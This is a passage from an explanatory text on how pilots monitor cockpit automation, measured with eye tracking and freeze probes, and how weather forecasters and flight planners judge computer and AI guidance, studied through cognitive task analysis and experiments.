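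The standard advice to pilots is to watch the mode annunciations and read changes aloud, and more than a third of the Brazilian pilots thought this the best remedy. Hemant Bhana, writing in AeroSafety World (2010), asked more than 270 pilots at one American airline how often they deliberately checked the mode. During manoeuvres such as starting a descent, 76 percent said they did so nearly every time. After an interruption, such as a problem in the cabin, only 20 percent said so, and 13 percent said they hardly ever did. Bhana pointed out that the airline's manual required pilots to check modes in flight but had almost nothing about checking them after a distraction, and he concluded that clear written procedures improve monitoring. However, he had no second airline with a different manual for comparison, and pilots may find it harder to remember a check just after a distraction. Pilots may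 also overstate how often they look at the annunciations, which researchers can check by tracking their eyes.

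## Where pilots look while the autopilot flies

An eye tracker uses cameras, fixed in the cockpit or mounted on glasses, to work out many times a second where a person is looking. In 2007 Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published an experiment on the Boeing 747-400 that combined eye tracking with a record of what pilots did and a test of what they knew about the automation.

### From eye movements to percentages

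Eyes move in jumps and rest on one spot between them, usually for a fraction of a second. People take in almost all visual detail during these pauses, which are called fixations.

To analyze thousands of fixations, researchers divide the cockpit into areas of interest, such as the airspeed scale or the map. A dwell is a series of fixations within one area that ends when the eyes land somewhere else. In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, a review for the FAA, Sarter (2024) defines the most common measure, percentage dwell time, as the time spent looking at one area divided by the time spent looking at all areas.

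The researcher's choice of areas affects what a study can find. The mode annunciations occupy a narrow strip at the top of the main flight display. A study that treats that display as one area cannot distinguish a glance at the mode from a glance at the airspeed. The 747-400 researchers gave the autothrottle, roll and pitch modes an area each.

Percentages also leave out the order and timing of glances. A pilot who checks the airspeed every few seconds can spend the same percentage of time on it as one who stares at it for a minute and then ignores it. And a fixation shows only where the eyes were pointing. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* lists several ways attention can be elsewhere. A pilot may be listening to the radio or thinking about a holiday. Pilots may also see what they expect to see, as when a crew checks the flaps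 before take-off and misses a wrong setting. They can also notice movement from the corner of the eye without fixating on it.

### The 747-400 experiment

Pilots who lose track of the automation may be scanning the displays badly, or they may misunderstand how the system behaves. Mumaw (2000) presented which explanation was right as a central question of the study in *What's it doing now?*, a talk given just after the team had collected its data. The answer matters because an airline would address the first problem with scanning practice and the second by teaching pilots how the automation works.

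The researchers recruited ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, all of whom flew only the 747-400. Each flew a simulated one-hour trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles using the airline's real checklists, with an experimenter as the other pilot.

Several of the planted events were changes that air traffic control might ask for on any flight. Changing the runway deleted the take-off speeds from the computer. A turn away from the programmed route took the aircraft out of lateral and vertical navigation, and the pilot had to re-engage both. Near the end, the radio beam that guides the descent failed and its marker vanished from the display, much as in the earlier test with 737 pilots.

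In three other events, once during the climb and twice during the descent, the researchers made the display show a mode that would not normally appear at that point. The aircraft kept flying correctly, so a pilot could detect the false mode annunciation only by reading it and knowing that it did not belong there.

On average, the pilots spent 31 percent of the time looking at the main flight display and 25 percent looking at the map. They spent only 2.5 percent looking at the mode annunciations, and these glances lasted 0.4 seconds, compared with 0.6 seconds for the other instruments on the same display.

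Sarter describes pilots as rarely looking at the annunciations, but the glances were perhaps more brief than rare. Looking at them 2.5 percent of the time adds up to 90 seconds in an hour. That is about 225 glances of 0.4 seconds each, or one every 16 seconds on average.

Between 10 and 12 of the 20 pilots looked at each false annunciation, on more than thirty occasions in all. Only one pilot noticed that the mode was inappropriate, once, early in the descent.

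The result is striking, but the false codes were a slightly unfair test. When pilots showed no surprise or confusion and did not intervene, the researchers inferred that they had not noticed the code. A pilot who saw an odd code while the aircraft was doing what it should might have blamed the simulator and said nothing.

### Bad scanning or wrong expectations

Another planted event avoids this objection because the mode was real and had consequences. Air traffic control changed the cruise altitude. When the pilot typed in the new altitude, the automation went into VNAV ALT mode, which holds the aircraft's altitude even when it reaches the planned descent point. To descend on time, the pilot had to return the automation to VNAV PTH, the mode that follows the planned path.

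Mumaw and Billman report that four of the 20 pilots did so. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT annunciation but took no action, so the remaining seven apparently never looked at it.

The nine had already looked at the right spot, so better scanning would not have helped them. They may have looked without registering the code, or registered it without knowing what it meant for the descent. To help tell these possibilities apart, the researchers asked the pilots after the flight how each of the VNAV modes behaves. During the flight, many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend had been surprised and had not understood why. A pilot who knew what VNAV ALT does and had merely overlooked it should have been able to work out the reason once the aircraft stayed level.

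Bad scanning may not explain the seven, because what people expect also affects where they look. A model that Wickens helped develop predicts eye movements from four things: how conspicuous a display is, how much effort it takes to look there, how often the person expects something new, and how valuable the information is. A pilot who does not know that changing the cruise altitude can change the mode has little reason to check the mode afterwards. The study design can show that a failure was not due to where the pilot looked, but when a pilot did not look, it cannot show whether the reason was habit or a wrong expectation.

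### A wrong mode on the approach

The false codes in the 747-400 study had no effect on the aircraft. In the experiment described earlier, Johnson and Pritchett instead planted a mode that made the aircraft dive, to see how long pilots would take to notice the dive and find its cause.

The researchers based the scenario on the crash of an Airbus A320 near Strasbourg in January 1992, in which the crew may have selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they wanted an angle of 3.3 degrees. The twelve pilots flew one at a time and called out the settings, and an experimenter acting as co-pilot typed them in. The first three approaches were normal. On the fourth, the autopilot was in the wrong mode, which gave a descent of 3,200 feet per minute instead of an angle of 3.2 degrees.

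One pilot noticed at once and asked for the mode to be corrected. Another took over by hand after losing about 1,500 feet. Six more took over only at about 500 feet above the ground, which Johnson and Pritchett judged too low to avoid hitting it, and four never took over. (Their written summary gives seven pilots at 500 feet, but that would make thirteen in all.)

All twelve commented on the high rate of descent, so they were paying attention, but most of them had no explanation for it. Some asked for speed brakes or a slightly shallower angle, which makes sense only if the aircraft is still in the angle mode. Others hesitated because they thought the steep descent might be necessary to hold the angle they had asked for. Only two noticed the mode annunciations, both after they had acted.

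The pilots' own accounts of what alerted them may not be reliable either. At 500 feet, the height above the ground appeared on the transparent display in front of the windscreen. Most of the pilots who took over did so soon afterwards, but only one mentioned this reading when asked what had alerted them. The researchers had no eye tracker, so they could not check whether the others had looked at it.

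The experiment probably exaggerates how often a real crew would miss the mode. Johnson and Pritchett deliberately misled the pilots about the purpose of the study so that they would watch the transparent display, which did not show the mode. None of the pilots had flown an A320 or used such a display before, and the simulator had no ground proximity warning. The co-pilot, who might have caught the error on a real flight, introduced it in the experiment. The pilots' reasoning is still informative, because they noticed the aircraft behaving strangely and tried to explain it in terms of the mode they believed they were in.

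### Do two pilots see more than one?

On an airliner, one pilot flies and the other monitors, so a mode change that one of them misses may still be caught. For *Mode Monitoring and Call-Outs*, Björklund and colleagues (2006) tracked the eyes of twelve professional pilots on simulated flights from Amsterdam to London. As Sarter summarises the results, the pilots commanded 247 of the 418 mode changes and the automation made the other 171 itself. The pilots looked at the mode annunciation within ten seconds for 47 percent of the changes and between ten and twenty seconds for another 13 percent. They never checked it for about 40 percent.

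Even the 47 percent may overstate how often pilots deliberately checked the changes. If these pilots glanced at the annunciations about as often as the 747-400 pilots did, they would have looked within ten seconds of roughly half the changes by chance. How often they looked also did not differ significantly between changes started by the pilot and changes started by the automation. If pilots were deliberately confirming their own selections, they would probably look more often after those.

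On the other hand, a whole crew probably misses fewer than 40 percent of the changes. The flying pilot checked 56 percent of them and the monitoring pilot 65 percent. The 40 percent figure is about the average of their miss rates, so it seems to count each pilot separately. If the two pilots' lapses were unrelated, both would have missed only about 15 percent of the changes.

*Concurrent pilot instrument monitoring in the automated multi-crew airline cockpit* (Jarvis, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that the lapses are independent. Seventeen Boeing 737 crews flew approaches by hand and with the autopilot. The table shows how many seconds each pilot spent on average looking at the main attitude display, which indicates whether the nose and wings are level, and at the main navigation display.

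| Pilot and display | By hand | With the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude | 212.8 | 47.8 |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude | 58.5 | 39.8 |
| Flying pilot, navigation | 18.0 | 52.5 |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation | 36.4 | 50.5 |

The two pilots divided their attention among the displays very differently during manual flight, but with the autopilot on, each spent almost as much time on any given display as the other did. Jarvis suggested that some accidents blamed on too little monitoring may have involved two pilots monitoring the same things. However, these figures are total viewing times, and two pilots with the same totals could still be looking at different displays at any given moment.

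In a study by the French investigators, BEA, both pilots failed to notice their aircraft drifting off its assigned track during a go-around, in which a crew breaks off a landing and climbs away. The flying pilot missed the drift while concentrating on the climb for 22 seconds. The monitoring pilot missed it because he or she was busy with the flaps and looked only at them and the airspeed.

How often pilots look at the annunciations also varies widely between studies. In a NASA simulator, where ten crews flew approaches full of unexpected events, Dill and Young (2015) found that the flying pilot looked at them every 9.5 seconds and the monitoring pilot every 4.1 seconds. Approaches involve more mode changes than an hour-long flight that is partly cruise, so pilots may look more often because there is more to see. A figure for how often pilots check the mode is hard to interpret without knowing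 the phase of flight.

### Stopping the flight to ask

The main alternative to eye tracking measures what pilots know instead of where they look. Mica Endsley, an American engineer, developed it to measure situation awareness, which is knowing what is happening around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The researcher freezes a simulated flight without warning and blanks the displays. The pilot then answers questions such as what the altitude is or which mode is active, and the researcher compares the answers with the simulator's record.

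This method counts what a pilot has learned by ear or from the corner of the eye, but not what the pilot looked at without taking in. It also avoids waiting until the end of the flight, when pilots may have forgotten what they knew at the time.

The usual objection is that the freeze changes the task. It might break the pilot's concentration, and the questions may show the pilot what the researcher cares about, which is the problem Sarter and Woods raised. Mumaw and Billman add that pilots may start monitoring in order to answer the questions.

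Endsley tested the first worry with fighter pilots in simulated air combat and reported in 1995 that stopping the simulation did not measurably affect their performance. This is fairly good evidence that short stops do little harm, at least in that task. But pilots can perform equally well while looking at different things, so the result does not show whether the questions change what they monitor.

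Van de Merwe and colleagues (2012) paused a simulated A320 flight and told the twelve pilots that something would go wrong when it resumed. Afterwards the pilots looked less at the main flight display and the map and much more at the display that reports faults. The warning was a much stronger hint about where to look than a question about altitude, so a typical freeze presumably has a smaller effect. The study also had no group that was paused and told nothing, so it did not measure the effect of the pause alone.

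Diez and colleagues (2001) combined questions with eye tracking. They interrupted five Boeing 777 pilots several times as they flew a desktop simulation of the 747-400 and asked them to recall as much as they could. The pilots were good at remembering altitude, airspeed, engine power and position. They could say whether some mode was engaged but often not which one, especially with vertical navigation (VNAV). They tended to have looked 0.2 to 0.3 seconds longer at the indications they recalled correctly.

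The study is weak on its own because it had only five pilots, who were not flying their usual aircraft, but its results agree with the eye-tracking evidence that pilots follow the aircraft more closely than the automation. Pilots may also recall a code poorly because it is always on the screen and they have no need to memorise it, yet they might still know what it means when they see it. Mumaw and Billman therefore regard the right control action, taken in time, as perhaps the best evidence of awareness. The VNAV ALT event tested awareness in this way, because a pilot who understood the mode had to act.

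Researchers can also ask pilots directly about their attention. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler had 18 experienced pilots fly an arrival into New York in a 747-400 simulator. From time to time, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, planning ahead, or thinking about something unrelated to the flight. Their minds did wander, though the pilots seemed able to avoid this when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. Asking can reveal lapses that an eye tracker could easily miss, but it relies on pilots admitting to them.

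### Using gaze to train and assist pilots

More recent studies have tried to find out what good monitoring looks like. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study* (Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues, 2021), 19 airline first officers monitored a captain who was secretly working with the researchers. The first officers had to make sure the aircraft met altitude or speed restrictions and the flaps came out on time. Those who succeeded looked more at whichever display mattered most for the problem at hand, while those who failed showed no clear change in where they looked from one problem to the next. But teaching pilots to copy the successful ones' eye movements might not help if the successful ones looked in the right place because they already understood the problem.

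Some researchers hope that cockpits could use gaze to help pilots during flight. PsyPost's *New study reveals how gaze behavior differs between pilots* reports an experiment with 28 people, mostly officer cadets, on a desktop flight simulation. From eye movements alone, a computer model identified whether a person was the flying or the monitoring pilot with 97 percent accuracy, relying mainly on how often and how long they looked at a tracking task. But the two roles involve different work, so eye movements would be expected to differ. The suggested use is a system that would detect when a pilot is overloaded and take over the radio. That system would have to distinguish a struggling pilot from one who is merely busy.

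Such a system would also need a standard for where the pilot should look. Some cars have cameras that can warn a driver who looks away from the road, but the right place for a pilot to look changes with the phase of flight, the pilot's role and what the automation is doing. Sarter found that existing guidance mostly describes the results of good monitoring, with little detail on how pilots should achieve it.

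## Weather forecasters and computer forecasts: interviewing experts

Eye tracking shows where experts look, but researchers usually have to ask them how they reason. Cognitive task analysis is a family of methods for finding out what skilled people notice, know and decide while working. It includes several kinds of interview, along with observation and the study of documents.

Weather forecasters are good subjects for these methods because they have worked with computers for decades and usually learn within a day or two whether they were right. A computer model calculates how the atmosphere will develop, and a forecaster decides whether to follow, adjust or override the result. Forecasters call this result "guidance", a word they also use for the output of any other tool that helps them predict the weather.

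Forecasters have had good reason to adjust model output. In the two decades to about 2013, forecasters at the US Weather Prediction Center improved on two American models by 20 to 40 percent when predicting an inch or more of rain in a day, and on the leading European model by 5 to 15 percent. The forecasters worked from model output, so these figures measure what they added to it. The margin may well be different with today's AI weather models. These averages don't show how a forecaster knows when to depart from a model, and researchers have used interviews to find out.

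### The critical decision method

The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed the critical decision method in the 1980s from Flanagan's critical incident technique. Klein and MacGregor's *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (1988) is an early report on this work, written for the US Army. In Klein's theory of recognition-primed decision making, experienced people under time pressure recognise a situation as a familiar kind, think of an action that usually works, and imagine carrying it out to check for problems. They rarely compare options. If Klein is right, experts will give poor answers to general questions about how they weigh alternatives, so it is better to have them recall one occasion and ask what they saw.

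The interview goes over the same incident four times. On the first pass, the interviewer asks for a difficult case in which the expert's decisions affected the outcome, since an expert and a beginner might do the same thing in an easy case. The expert then chooses the incident and tells the story with few interruptions.

On the second pass, the interviewer and the expert build a timeline. The interviewer writes down each event and decision with its time and reads the list back, and the expert corrects it. Gaps show where to ask more questions. If the expert changed their mind at six o'clock and the timeline has nothing between four and six, the interviewer asks what happened in those two hours.

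In the third pass, the interviewer deepens the account by asking set questions about each decision. These cover cues (what did you see or hear?), goals (what were you trying to achieve?) and options (what else could you have done, and why didn't you?). The interviewer also asks whether the situation resembled an earlier one and what the expert expected to happen next.

On the last pass, the interviewer asks "what if?" questions, such as what the expert would have done if a certain reading had been normal, or what a less experienced colleague would have done. The answers help show which cues mattered, but they are the weakest evidence in the interview because they describe hypothetical actions.

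The psychologist Robert Hoffman's *Protocols for Cognitive Task Analysis* (2005) contains prepared forms for many such methods, several of which he had used with forecasters. One of them, the Recent Case Walkthrough, is a shortened version of Klein's interview that asks about the person's most recent problem and omits the "what if" pass. Hoffman intended it mainly to teach the researcher about the work and to build rapport. Some of its questions are about guidance: when the person looked at it, how they knew whether to trust it, whether they modified it, and what information they used to do so. Unlike a rating from 0 to 10, the answers can show why someone trusts a model.

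### An invented interview

In an invented example, a computer model predicted one morning in May that fog at a coastal airport would clear by 9:00. The forecaster on duty predicted fog until noon, and the fog cleared at 11:40. When an interviewer asked her why she overrode the model, she said she just didn't like the look of it.

In her first account, she saw the model's prediction at 4:30, decided it was wrong, and issued her own forecast at 6:00. The interviewer asks about the hour and a half in between. She remembers checking an offshore buoy at about 5:15 and discussing the forecast with a colleague at 5:40. The interviewer adds both to the timeline and goes through it again, asking the set questions.

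| Time | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 4:30 | What did you notice about the guidance? | It cleared the fog by 9:00. It had done that all week and been right. |
| 5:15 | What information did you use? | The water temperature at the buoy. It was three degrees colder than the model assumed. |
| 5:15 | Did this remind you of an earlier case? | Yes, a morning two years ago. I went with the model, and several flights had to divert. |
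| 5:40 | What else did you consider doing? | Keeping 9:00 and adding that the fog might last. But the airlines need a time they can plan fuel around. |
| 6:00 | What would have told you that you were wrong? | The edge of the fog pulling back on the satellite picture soon after sunrise. |

The interviewer then asks what she would have done if the buoy's readings had matched the model. She says she would have accepted 9:00. She thinks a newer colleague would have accepted it despite the mismatch, because the model had been right all week.

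The interview has turned "I didn't like the look of it" into a cue, a belief about when the model goes wrong, and a way for the forecaster to catch her own mistake. An instructor could teach all three, and a designer could display the model's assumed water temperature next to the buoy's reading. But the interview does not prove that the cold water kept the fog in place, or even that it was her reason for doubting the model at the time, since she may have worked it out later.

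One success also doesn't show how often she overrides a model that is right. As in Woods's example of a person checking a machine's answers, overriding helps only if she does it much more often when the machine is wrong than when it is right. An interviewer who collects only stories of experts outperforming the computer will get a flattering picture of them, so it helps to ask about a mistaken override too.

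### Documents, knowledge audits and concept maps

Hoffman advises researchers to read the manuals before they interview anyone. In a study of people who interpret aerial photographs, he thought it would have been senseless to use an expert's time to ask what limestone is. But manuals leave out much of what experts do. One forecaster had a useful rule that an employer would be unlikely to put in an official procedure. She predicted when fog would lift by looking toward the city centre and counting the floors she could see. If the tenth floor was still hidden at 10:00, she expected that pilots could not take off until after lunch.

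The knowledge audit is an interview technique that gathers many short examples instead of one long story. The interviewer asks about times when the person improvised, noticed something wrong, or trusted their own judgement against the data or the equipment. The audit covers more situations than the critical decision method but yields less detail about each. Some of the questions also invite boasting. In one, the interviewer remarks that experts see patterns novices cannot, then asks for a time when the person predicted something that others did not, though Hoffman's form includes a follow-up question about whether the person was right.

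Concept mapping records how an expert thinks the parts of a subject fit together. The expert names the important concepts. The interviewer writes each one in a box and joins the boxes with labelled lines, so that every linked pair reads as a short statement, such as "cold water cools moist air". The expert corrects the map as it grows. *A Method for Eliciting, Preserving, and Sharing the Knowledge of Forecasters* (Hoffman, Coffey and colleagues, 2006) addresses the expertise that weather offices lose when people retire or move to another post. The office can keep a forecaster's map after the forecaster leaves. Concept maps are better suited to recording what someone knows about sea fog than how they decide to override a computer model.

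Researchers also watch forecasters work, because people forget to mention what they do every day. Hoffman's protocols include ways to record the workspace, the activities, where they happen and each person's role. Hoffman suggests that researchers who plan to check their results against written procedures may do better not to read the procedures at the start. This is sensible, since an observer who already knows the official procedure will tend to see people following it.

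Finally, Hoffman recommends interviewing the people who use the forecasts, such as pilots, about times they were confident in a forecast and times they doubted it. A new tool could make forecasters' work easier without helping the pilots.

### Deciding who is an expert

To study experts, a researcher must first identify them. Hoffman adapted a scale from the craft guilds for this purpose. An apprentice is still learning, and a journeyman can do a day's work unsupervised. An expert is unusually accurate and can handle rare, difficult cases. A master also teaches others or sets the standards of the trade. Researchers can place people on this scale using each person's experience, measured performance and reputation among colleagues, and Hoffman recommends using more than one of these.

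Experience is the easiest measure of expertise to estimate, but it does not separate people very well. A common rule of thumb is that expertise takes 10,000 hours of practice, and the most senior forecasters in one of Hoffman's projects had logged 40,000 to 50,000. Hoffman suggests halving people's own estimates, because time-and-motion studies from the early twentieth century found that workers spent only about half their time at work on the task itself. This correction is crude because those studies were mostly of manual jobs. Even after halving, the most senior people in several fields are estimated to have well over 10,000 hours, and Hoffman warns that years in a job do not guarantee expertise.

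The researcher gathers colleagues' opinions by having forecasters rate one another or sort cards with names on them into piles. Because judging coworkers is awkward, Hoffman suggests that the researcher should not know whom a forecaster is rating. These ratings can identify people whom the researcher would miss by counting only years on the job. In one organisation, staff generally went to longer-serving colleagues for information, but the person they consulted most was not the longest-serving.

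In *Proficiency Scaling of Warning Forecasters*, LaDue, Heinselman and Hoffman (2013) wanted to know whether a new kind of weather radar helped beginners and experts equally, but they found it difficult to recruit clearly different groups. They asked regional offices of the US National Weather Service for some of their best forecasters of dangerous storms, and for others who had taken the basic radar course within the past year. Only three of the twelve participants had taken the course that recently. One supposed beginner had taken it five years earlier and had a great deal of experience chasing storms. LaDue and colleagues concluded that their two groups did not contrast strongly. Comparing mislabelled groups tends to understate the difference that skill makes.

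Performance scores have problems too, because they depend on the storm. All twelve forecasters worked through the same recorded storms. For a weak tornado in one storm, 92 percent of their warning times beat a national average of 18 minutes, but for a tornado in another storm, only 58 percent did. A difference in scores between two forecasters in different parts of the country may therefore reflect the storms they happened to get.

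### What the best military forecasters did

In the best-known comparison of strong and weak forecasters, Rebecca Pliske, Beth Crandall and Gary Klein studied military forecasters around 2000. They distinguished several styles of work, three of which LaDue and colleagues adopted for the National Weather Service. "Scientists" adapt their approach to the day's main problem, question their own reasoning and imagine what could go wrong. "Proceduralists" apply the same strategies to every situation. "Mechanics" follow the standard procedure just to get the job done and have little interest in why it works.

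Pliske and her colleagues also counted several kinds of mental activity in forecasters' accounts of how they had made a forecast. LaDue and colleagues report these results by skill level.

| Activity in the account | High skill | Medium skill | Low skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing patterns or departures from them | 3.8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Seeking information | 3.8 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| Organising and explaining the information | 5.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
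| Describing a mental picture of the weather | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Reflecting on their own thinking | 1.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The best forecasters sought information most often, although the weakest did so slightly more often than the middle group. The largest difference was in explaining what the data meant, which the best forecasters did more than three times as often as the weakest.

LaDue and Cohen (2018), in *Facilitating the Self-Directed Learning Efforts of Professional Meteorologists*, write that the best forecasters in this research had a highly visual understanding of the weather, recognised patterns well and used their sources of information flexibly. These skills probably affect how they use computer models. A forecaster with their own picture of the weather can notice when a model's output doesn't match it, whereas one who follows the same routine with the same products every day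 will catch a model's error only if the routine happens to include the right check.

According to a review in the CMOS Bulletin, a Canadian meteorological magazine, a book on expert forecasters argues that forecasters who rely on models and rules of thumb hold back their own development, whereas experts build up a memory of many past successes and failures. This resembles Bainbridge's concern that operators lose skills they no longer use. But it is hard to tell cause from effect, because a forecaster who understands the weather poorly has good reason to rely on the model. Experts can also use excellent rules of thumb, as the forecaster who counted floors in the fog did.

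The evidence about the very best forecasters is also thin. According to LaDue and Cohen, only two of the military forecasters had reached that level, so the description of experts may partly reflect those two individuals. LaDue and colleagues found another weakness in counting explanations when they began to apply the scheme to their own twelve forecasters. Even the young ones readily explained what the patterns on the radar meant, because the basic course had taught them to. Among well-trained people, the count may reflect what they were taught to say as much as how well they forecast.

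### Forecasters judging AI guidance

By the early 2020s, developers were offering forecasters guidance from machine-learning programs, which learn patterns from past data. Cains, Wirz and colleagues interviewed 16 National Weather Service forecasters about this guidance between October 2021 and May 2022 for *Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (2024). Each forecaster came from a different office, and half had at least 16 years of service. The online interviews typically lasted an hour and a half.

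Before the interview, the forecasters recalled a recent severe storm that had been hard to predict and kept it in mind while rating which facts about new guidance they would need. The interviewers then asked about the same storm, to tie the answers to real work. They borrowed the first step of the critical decision method but did not go over the incident several times.

The forecasters next saw one of two prototypes they had never used. Nine saw a neural network that predicts what form storms will take, such as a long line or a supercell (a rotating storm that often brings large hail). Seven saw a different kind of program, which predicts the chance of hail at least an inch across. The forecasters rated their prototype's trustworthiness from 0 to 10, then thought aloud as they read about six of its features and sorted each by whether it made the prototype more or less trustworthy.

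The first trustworthiness ratings ranged from 2 to 8, and three forecasters declined to give one because they knew too little. Those who gave high ratings said the output matched their own understanding of how storms behave or filled a gap in their tools. Statistics on how well the predictions had matched real storms made the guidance more trustworthy to 14 of the 16 forecasters. Details about the developers did so for 11, partly because the team included people with forecasting experience. All nine who could explore the storm predictions on an interactive website counted that in the guidance's favour.

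The forecasters were most divided when they learned that the developers had trained the neural network on the output of one weather model and then applied it to another. Four thought better of the guidance for this, three did not change their opinion and two thought worse of it. Those two had a valid concern, since a neural network can perform worse on data from a source it was not trained on.

The forecasters also disagreed about how much they needed to understand a model before using it. One was willing to start using any model that performed well without knowing what was in it. Another distrusted black boxes: "I do not believe it until I understand it and see it in action." Several said they had far more guidance than they had time to read. They preferred to learn how a tool works before the storm season, and during a storm they relied on the few products they knew best.

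Nearly everything the researchers showed the forecasters raised their ratings of the guidance's trustworthiness. This calls for some caution, because the interviewers belonged to the same research project as the developers, and forecasters may have rated the guidance generously out of politeness. The developers took no part in the interviews or the analysis, however. The study also could not measure calibration, because nobody compared the ratings with how well the forecasters would have done by following the guidance, so we don't know whether a rise from 4 to 7 was warranted.

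Cains and colleagues also showed some forecasters a version that never called the guidance AI, and found no meaningful difference in the responses. With 16 people split between two versions and two products, they could have detected only a very large effect. The unlabelled version still named the method, a convolutional neural network (CNN), and two forecasters said later that the term "CNN" had made them think of AI.

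A related paper, *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (2024), reports that forecasters were strongly committed to giving the best possible forecast with whatever tools would help. It also reports that their views of AI changed during the study. This is a common difficulty with interviews about new technology, because people form their opinions while answering the questions.

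These forecasters were giving first impressions of prototypes. Since then, AI models that predict global weather have entered regular service, at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts in February 2025 and at the US weather agency, NOAA, that December. Forecasters told Cains and colleagues that before trusting a model, they needed to use it repeatedly in their own area and see where it fails, and they can now do so. Their knowledge of the older models' mistakes may not help much, because those models calculate the weather from physical equations, while the new ones learn to predict it from past weather. If an office keeps both the AI guidance and the forecast it issued, researchers can also go beyond ratings and check how often forecasters changed the AI's prediction and whether the changes improved it.

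### Testing the interviews

Researchers in weather offices can check part of a forecaster's account against the forecasts and model output, which are marked with their time of issue, but they cannot check the forecaster's reasons this way. A forecaster who knows how the storm turned out may wrongly remember having expected it, and going over the incident four times could make a mistaken memory more detailed but no more accurate.

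LaDue and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing forecasters about a case they had just worked through in a simulation. The forecasters narrated a video of their computer screen, so they did not have to remember what they had looked at or in what order, though they could still invent reasons for why they had looked at it.

Asking people to reason aloud while they work avoids the delay, but it can change their reasoning. LaDue and Cohen describe a course in which students wrote an explanation of their forecast every other week, and some aspects of their forecasts were better in those weeks. An expert who has to explain each step to a researcher may likewise work more carefully than usual.

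The findings also depend on who analyses the interviews. Cains and colleagues sorted hundreds of pages of transcripts into themes, revising their categories as they read and treating their own judgement as part of the method. Another team could reasonably have arrived at different themes. The usual test is to have two people separately apply the same categories to the same transcripts and count how often they agree. Good agreement shows that the categories are clear, but it doesn't show that the interviewer asked the right questions, because both people are working from the same interview. Hoffman recommends that interviewers work in pairs and take separate notes until they have enough practice. He also advises them to think twice before recording, because transcripts take so long to prepare and code. But without a recording, nobody can later check what both note-takers left out.

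Language models can now transcribe and code an interview in minutes, which removes most of Hoffman's objection to recording. Researchers can check the coding by having two people code a sample without seeing the model's answers, then seeing whether the model agrees with each of them as often as they agree with each other. Language models can also conduct the interview, but this is harder to check because a transcript does not contain the questions a better interviewer would have asked. Hoffman's interviewers have to convince the people they interview that they are not there to find fault. Experts often bend the official rules to get their work done, and a forecaster might be less willing to admit this to a program supplied by their employer.

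A more practical test is whether people learn better from training based on such interviews. When researchers pooled studies from several fields, trainees whose course drew on cognitive task analysis outperformed those taught in other ways by an average of 0.87 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee in the first group did better than about 81 percent of the second. The benefit varied widely with the type of analysis and the kind of training, and the number of studies was fairly small. Some of the benefit may also come from the extra work designers put into a course when they spend weeks with experts. Trainees can benefit even if the experts were wrong about their own reasoning. The forecaster in the invented interview might really have reacted to something in the satellite picture, but a beginner who learns from her to check the buoy could still make better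 forecasts.

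## Flight planners given a computer's suggestion

Researchers can avoid relying on an expert's memory by giving the expert a problem and a computer's advice, then recording what the expert does and says while working out an answer. Emilie Roth, Kevin Bennett and David Woods did this in a study published in 1987, two years after Woods admitted that little was known about how people handle a machine's solutions.

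### Technicians and an expert system

Roth and her colleagues studied technicians using an expert system, a program built on rules gathered from specialists, to find faults in an electromechanical device. The program ran the diagnosis, giving the technician one check at a time and taking in each result until it identified a fault. The designers expected the technician to do little more than supply data. The researchers recorded the technician's exchanges with the program, actions and remarks, and compared them with the course the designers had planned.

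The diagnosis often strayed from that course. Some instructions were vague, so a technician had to know the device well enough to guess what the program needed. A wrong entry could make the program look for the wrong fault. Other problems were outside the program's knowledge. It could not detect this, so any recovery depended on the technician.

Some technicians only carried out the instructions and typed in the results. They did worse than those who formed their own ideas about the fault, judged whether the program was on the right track, and redirected it when it wasn't. This is evidence against the kind of design Woods had criticised, in which the person serves the machine's reasoning. But only a handful of technicians took part, and nobody assigned them to be passive or active. Those who redirected the program may have known the device better, in which case they would have done better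 with any program or with none. To separate the effect of a design from the skill of its users, researchers have to assign people to different designs at random.

### Three ways to plan a route

A group led by Philip Smith at Ohio State University ran such an experiment on flight planning. Airliners often have to change route in the air because of storms, traffic or a closed runway. The crew must weigh safety against fuel, time and the passengers' comfort, using forecasts that may be wrong. The work began with a cognitive task analysis of five airline crews in a simulator, as Smith, Layton and McCoy explain in *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*. The researchers used this analysis to build a test bed, a working planning program whose features they could switch on or off.

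The program showed a map with the aircraft, the weather and up to four possible routes. A second screen listed each route's altitudes, turbulence, flying time and remaining fuel. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, compared three versions:

- In the sketching version, the pilot built a route by clicking on one navigation point after another, and the computer filled in details such as altitudes and fuel.
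- In the request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had both of these tools, but it also displayed a suggested route as soon as the case opened, using limits of no turbulence and no rain.

Thirty airline pilots took part, with ten assigned at random to each version. They came from eight airlines and had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. After training, each pilot worked alone through the same four cases in the same order.

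Smith and McCoy (1991) describe their data collection in *Enroute Flight Planning*, a progress report written while the experiment was still running. The pilots thought aloud as they planned, a video camera recorded them, and the computer logged every action with its time. Before collecting any data, the researchers had drawn up categories for coding the pilots' behaviour, based on how they expected each version to affect it. After the last case, they asked each pilot to evaluate the full range of possible routes, including any the pilot had not considered.

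### When the suggestion was sound

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to the Chicago area. All 30 pilots went around it to the north. Nine of the ten pilots in the request group and nine in the automatic group took the exact route the computer proposed. Only two in the sketching group did, and six of the others in that group stayed further from the storm. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p < 0.004).

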